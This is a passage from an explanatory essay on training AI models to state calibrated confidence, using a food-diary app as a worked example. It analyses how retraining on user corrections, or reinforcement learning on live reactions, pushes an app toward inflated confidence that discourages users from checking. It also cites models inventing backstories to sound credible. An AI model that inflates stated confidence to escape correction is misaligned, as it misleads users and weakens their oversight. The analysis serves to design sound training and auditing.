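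Newer methods modify this approach. *RL-ARC* (2026), for example, also subtracts a Brier penalty from a correctness reward, and it uses the confidence the model states during its reasoning as well as at the end.

A scoring scheme can even be announced in the prompt, without any training. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) told models that a right answer was worth 1 point, a wrong one −1 and "I don't know" 0.4. If the chance of being right is q, answering earns 2q − 1 points on average, so it beats abstaining only when q is above 70%. The prompt also asked for a confidence figure and listed some principles of truthfulness. On questions about obscure facts, GPT-5 mini then answered 56% of the time instead of 97%, and the share of its answers that were wrong fell from 53% to 36%. Withholding the answers with the lowest stated confidence did slightly better for this model, at 32%, though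 its confidence was less well calibrated.

### Replacing "correct" with "not corrected"

Tan and colleagues warn that errors in grading the answers may affect the confidence a model learns from them. User corrections contain many such errors, because users miss mistakes and change correct entries.

Suppose the maker of the food diary marks an entry 1 if the user left it alone and 0 if the user changed it, then trains the app's stated confidence with the Brier score. The same formula holds, but q is now the chance that the user leaves the entry alone, so the training rewards accurate forecasts of the user's behaviour.

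If users behaved the same way at every confidence level, the error would be limited. In the earlier example, 30% of entries are wrong and users correct 21.5% of all entries, so the app learns to state 78.5% confidence when the accurate figure is 70%. Retraining on the next month's log would give 78.5% again, and the company could correct the figure by having experts check a sample.

The trouble starts when users check confident entries less, as the experiments suggest they do. A deliberately simple model shows where this can lead. When the app states confidence c, users check the entry with probability 1 − c. They correct every wrong entry they check and no others. They also change right entries at a rate f, for reasons of taste, whatever the app states. If a share e of the entries is wrong, the correction rate is

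e(1 − c) + (1 − e)f

The company retrains the app to forecast this rate. Writing u for 1 − c, the doubt that the app expresses, the next version's doubt is

u' = eu + (1 − e)f

Subtracting f from both sides gives u' − f = e(u − f). Each round of retraining therefore multiplies the distance between u and f by e. Since e is less than 1, the app's doubt moves towards f, and its stated confidence approaches 1 − f whatever the error rate.

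With e = 30% and f = 5%, an app that starts with an honest 70% goes to 87.5%, then 92.8%, then 94.3%, and on towards 95%. It is still right only 70% of the time. The same happens to easier and harder kinds of dish, at different speeds:

| Share of entries wrong | Honest confidence | After 1 round | After 2 rounds | After 3 rounds | After 10 rounds | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 94.5% | 94.9% | 95.0% | 95.0% | 95% |
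| 30% | 70% | 87.5% | 92.8% | 94.3% | 95.0% | 95% |
| 80% | 20% | 35.0% | 47.0% | 56.6% | 86.9% | 95% |

The app loses discrimination as well as calibration. For a while it still ranks the dishes correctly, because its stated confidence takes longest to reach 95% on the hardest ones. Eventually it states the same confidence for a dish it gets right nine times in ten as for one it gets right once in five.

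The problem would not be visible in the log. Users check 5% of the entries marked 95%, so they correct 5% of the wrong ones and change 5% of the right ones. Exactly 5% of these entries therefore get corrected. An auditor who took corrections for errors would find perfect calibration, and the Rogan-Gladen formula would be no help because its denominator would be zero.

### Performative prediction

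In the diary, stating 95% confidence makes a correction less likely. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls predictions like this performative because they influence the outcomes they are supposed to predict. In the paper's example, a bank decides that a loan applicant is likely to default and charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

Companies often respond to changing data by retraining, and Perdomo and colleagues study the effects of doing this repeatedly. They call a model performatively stable if retraining it on the data it produces gives back the same model. The diary is stable at 95%. A performatively optimal model has the lowest average penalty when its own influence on the data is counted, and it may differ from the stable model.

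They prove that retraining converges to a single stable model if the penalty function meets certain smoothness and curvature conditions and the data don't react too strongly to changes in the model. The Brier penalty meets those conditions here. A ten-point rise in the diary's stated confidence lowers the correction rate by 10 × e points, where e is the fraction of entries that are wrong. If 30% are wrong, the rate falls by three points. The fall is always smaller than the rise that caused it unless every entry is wrong. In that case, users would correct 40% of entries marked 60% and 10% of entries marked 90%, so any confidence the app stated would match the log.

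When outcomes depend too strongly on the model's predictions, retraining may never settle on stable predictions. Perdomo and colleagues give an example in which the outcome is 0 if the prediction is at least one half and 1 if it is lower. A model retrained on these outcomes alternates between predicting 1 and 0 forever.

Convergence only means that the app stops changing. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that one can always find predictions that are calibrated to the outcomes they shape, even under demanding definitions of calibration. But such predictions, he shows, may explain none of the variation in those outcomes. The diary at 95% has a similar problem, since its confidence matches the correction rate perfectly but doesn't distinguish one entry from another.

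### A model that takes its influence into account

Retraining on last month's log treats users' behaviour as fixed. Reinforcement learning on live reactions can go further by trying different confidence figures and reinforcing those that get the best reactions.

In the simple model with 30% of entries wrong, the average Brier penalty is 0.0475 when the app states 95% confidence. If the app states 100% instead, nobody checks the entries, and users change only the 3.5% that are right but not to their taste. The penalty then falls to 0.035, the lowest possible, although 100% is wrong even as a forecast of corrections because users still change some entries.

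Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues show in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) that this weakness is general. Under every strictly proper scoring rule, the best-scoring prediction in some situations differs from what the forecaster believes will happen after making it. In their simulations with the Brier score, the best-scoring prediction was often off by more than five or ten percentage points. For yes-or-no outcomes, they can design rules that keep the best-scoring prediction as close to honest as they like, but these rules make accuracy matter far more at some probabilities than at others, which would be impractical for training.

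Even a perfect rule of this kind wouldn't solve the food diary's problem. Oesterheld and colleagues count a prediction as honest if it matches what the forecaster believes about the outcome once the prediction is public. If the outcome is whether the user makes a correction, 95% passes that test. The diary needs to predict a different outcome, and correctness is the obvious choice, because stating 95% doesn't change whether the meat is pork or chicken.

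### Which assumptions matter

The assumption that users check with probability 1 − c is strong, since it means they check 30% of entries marked 70% and none marked 100%. Experiments have found that stated confidence has a weaker effect. In Kim and colleagues' study of medical questions, for example, people still rejected roughly a third or more of the wrong answers that came without a hedge.

The next table shows the end result of retraining under several assumptions. Users change 5% of correct entries except in the last row, where they change 5% of the correct entries they check.

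| How users behave | 10% of entries wrong | 30% wrong | 80% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest confidence, for comparison | 90% | 70% | 20% |
| They correct 60% of errors at every confidence level | 89.5% | 78.5% | 51.0% |
| They correct 50% of errors at 0% confidence, falling steadily to 30% at 100% | 92.3% | 86.7% | 70.2% |
| They check with probability 1 − c | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| The same, but they change right entries only when they check | 100% | 100% | 100% |

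The app loses all discrimination only if users stop checking altogether as its stated confidence approaches 100%. If users still correct some errors at that level, the app keeps ranking the dishes in the right order, but the gaps between its figures shrink and it is still badly overconfident about the hard ones. With the weaker and more realistic effect in the third row, an app that is right one time in five ends up stating 70%.

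Hiding the model's stated confidence from users would stop it from directly affecting how they check answers, and the results would be closer to the row with 60% detection. Users might still notice fewer of the errors in difficult dishes, so hiding the confidence wouldn't make the labels accurate.

The app's starting confidence can also affect where it settles. Suppose 30% of entries are wrong, and users check every entry below 80% confidence and none above it. An app that starts at 70% gets a correction rate of 33.5% and settles at 66.5%. An otherwise identical app that starts at 85% gets a correction rate of 3.5% and settles at 96.5%. Oesterheld and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a newspaper's stated probability of a bank run could prove accurate at 10%, 60% or 90%, because readers partly base their decision to withdraw money on it.

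All of these calculations assume that the answers stay fixed. If the company also trained the answers on users' reactions, as Cursor did with Composer and OpenAI did with GPT-4o, e would change along with everything else.

### Learning from listeners without trusting them

There is a good argument for including people's reactions in training, because a model may state an accurate percentage and still mislead readers, who also respond to its tone and level of detail. In *LACIE*, Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal found that models often supported trivia answers with invented backstories, such as having seen a film on the big screen. A reader could reasonably take such a story as a sign of knowledge, but a Brier score calculated from the stated percentage would not reflect its effect.

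LACIE, a training method from 2024, therefore considers how an answer comes across. A "speaker" model writes several answers to each of 10,000 trivia questions, and a "listener" model decides whether to accept each one. The researchers replace the answer itself with a placeholder before the listener sees the text, so that it has to judge by how confident the speaker sounds. They then compare the listener's decision with the known answer and rank the four possible results:

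| | Listener accepts | Listener rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Answer is right | Best | Second best |
| Answer is wrong | Worst | Best |

The speaker model learns from pairs of replies to prefer the one with the better result. After this training, people who judged the model's answers accepted 47% fewer wrong ones and didn't reject significantly more right ones. The model hedged more when it was unsure and wrote with more authority and detail when it was right. It also declined to answer more often, including on some questions it would have got right.

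Li and colleagues later found that LACIE did less to calibrate the percentage a model states. It lowered the average expected calibration error (ECE) of Llama 3.1 8B from 0.28 to 0.24, while ConfTuner lowered it to 0.11. That isn't surprising, since LACIE targets the listener's impression of the whole reply.

Linguistic calibration, which Band and colleagues proposed in 2024, applies a similar idea to longer texts. A simulated reader uses a passage the model wrote to forecast the answers to related questions, and training rewards the model according to how well those forecasts score against the known answers. For example, after reading a paragraph about fried rice, the reader might give a 70% chance that a restaurant portion exceeds 600 calories. If the paragraph made a doubtful claim sound certain, the reader's forecast would be too extreme and would score badly.

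Both methods avoid the drift towards 95% because they keep an answer key. In the Brier score, the reader's reaction replaces the stated confidence p, and correctness remains the outcome. A persuasive tone can sway the reader but doesn't affect correctness, so the model is penalized for persuading someone of a false answer. Training on "not corrected" uses the reaction as the outcome, so the same persuasion is rewarded. If LACIE had dropped its answer key and ranked every accepted answer above every rejected one, it would have trained the speaker to sound confident all the time.

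The simulated listeners are a weaker point because they may respond to hedges differently from a product's users, and a model could learn habits that work only in simulation. LACIE's test with human judges is reassuring, but it covered only 100 trivia questions, and a person looking at a photo of lunch has clues besides tone.

### What corrections can contribute

Corrections can still make an answer key cheaper to build. If a user changes "chicken" to "pork", an expert can start by comparing those two possibilities instead of identifying the meat from scratch. Corrections also show which kinds of dish the model tends to get wrong, so the company can collect more examples of them and train the model to recognise them better.

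Choosing entries because users corrected them can skew the confidence the app learns, though. In the diary example, users corrected 4% of the entries marked 90%, and experts found errors in 75% of the corrected entries and 8% of the untouched ones. If experts check 200 corrected and 500 untouched entries, 190 of the 700, or 27%, will be wrong. Training on these entries without adjustment would teach the app to state about 73%, although its true accuracy is 89%. The company has to weight the entries to match the full log, here by counting each untouched entry 9.6 times as heavily as each corrected one.

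Adding a few expert labels to a large pool of user corrections does little to correct the app's overconfidence. In the simple model with 30% of entries wrong, if experts label a random 10% of the entries used for training and users label the rest, the app's stated confidence settles at 91.6% instead of 95%. Even when experts supply half the labels, it settles at about 80%. Training on a smaller set of only expert labels would give noisier results, but they would be centered on the correct figure.

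Such a set needn't be enormous. ConfTuner used 2,000 questions, about the same as the 2,100 expert checks in the earlier plan for auditing three confidence levels. But a company that wanted to both train and audit would need two separate sets. Results from small models answering quiz questions may also be a poor guide to how many entries a food diary would require.

Users' reactions are most useful for testing whether people understand the model's stated confidence. The company could randomly assign users to see "90% sure", "very likely" or no indication, then have experts check a random sample of each group's entries. If users who saw words caught more errors in doubtful entries than users who saw numbers, without changing more correct entries, words would be the better way to express confidence. In this experiment, as in LACIE, the reactions measure how people interpret the model's statement,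 and the experts decide whether it was true.

### How calibrated confidence can still mislead

A calibrated model can avoid risk by being vague. Suppose "pork fried rice" has a 70% chance of being right and "rice dish" has a 98% chance. Under the reward used by Damani and colleagues, if the model states those chances as its confidence, the average reward is 0.49 for the first entry and 0.96 for the second. If the answer key accepts both, the training favours the less useful entry. The company can prevent this by counting an entry as right only if it is detailed enough.

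Confidence can also be right on average and wrong for particular people. If the app states 80% for everything and gets 95% of home-cooked meals and 65% of restaurant meals right, it is perfectly calibrated for a user who eats equal numbers of each. For someone who always eats out, 80% would be too high. A stronger requirement, called multicalibration, is that the figures also hold within chosen groups, but it gives no guarantee for groups that nobody thought to include.

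Calibration also doesn't guarantee that a model's statements are consistent with one another. Damani and colleagues asked their trained model the same question repeatedly and added up its confidence in the different answers it gave. On unfamiliar questions the total often exceeded 100%, although only one answer could be right. A user who saw only one of those answers couldn't know about the others.

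Finally, the confidence percentages cover only the items the app lists, just as those in a speech transcript cover only the words it includes. If the app omits two tablespoons of oil, the calorie total will be about 240 too low even if every percentage is calibrated.
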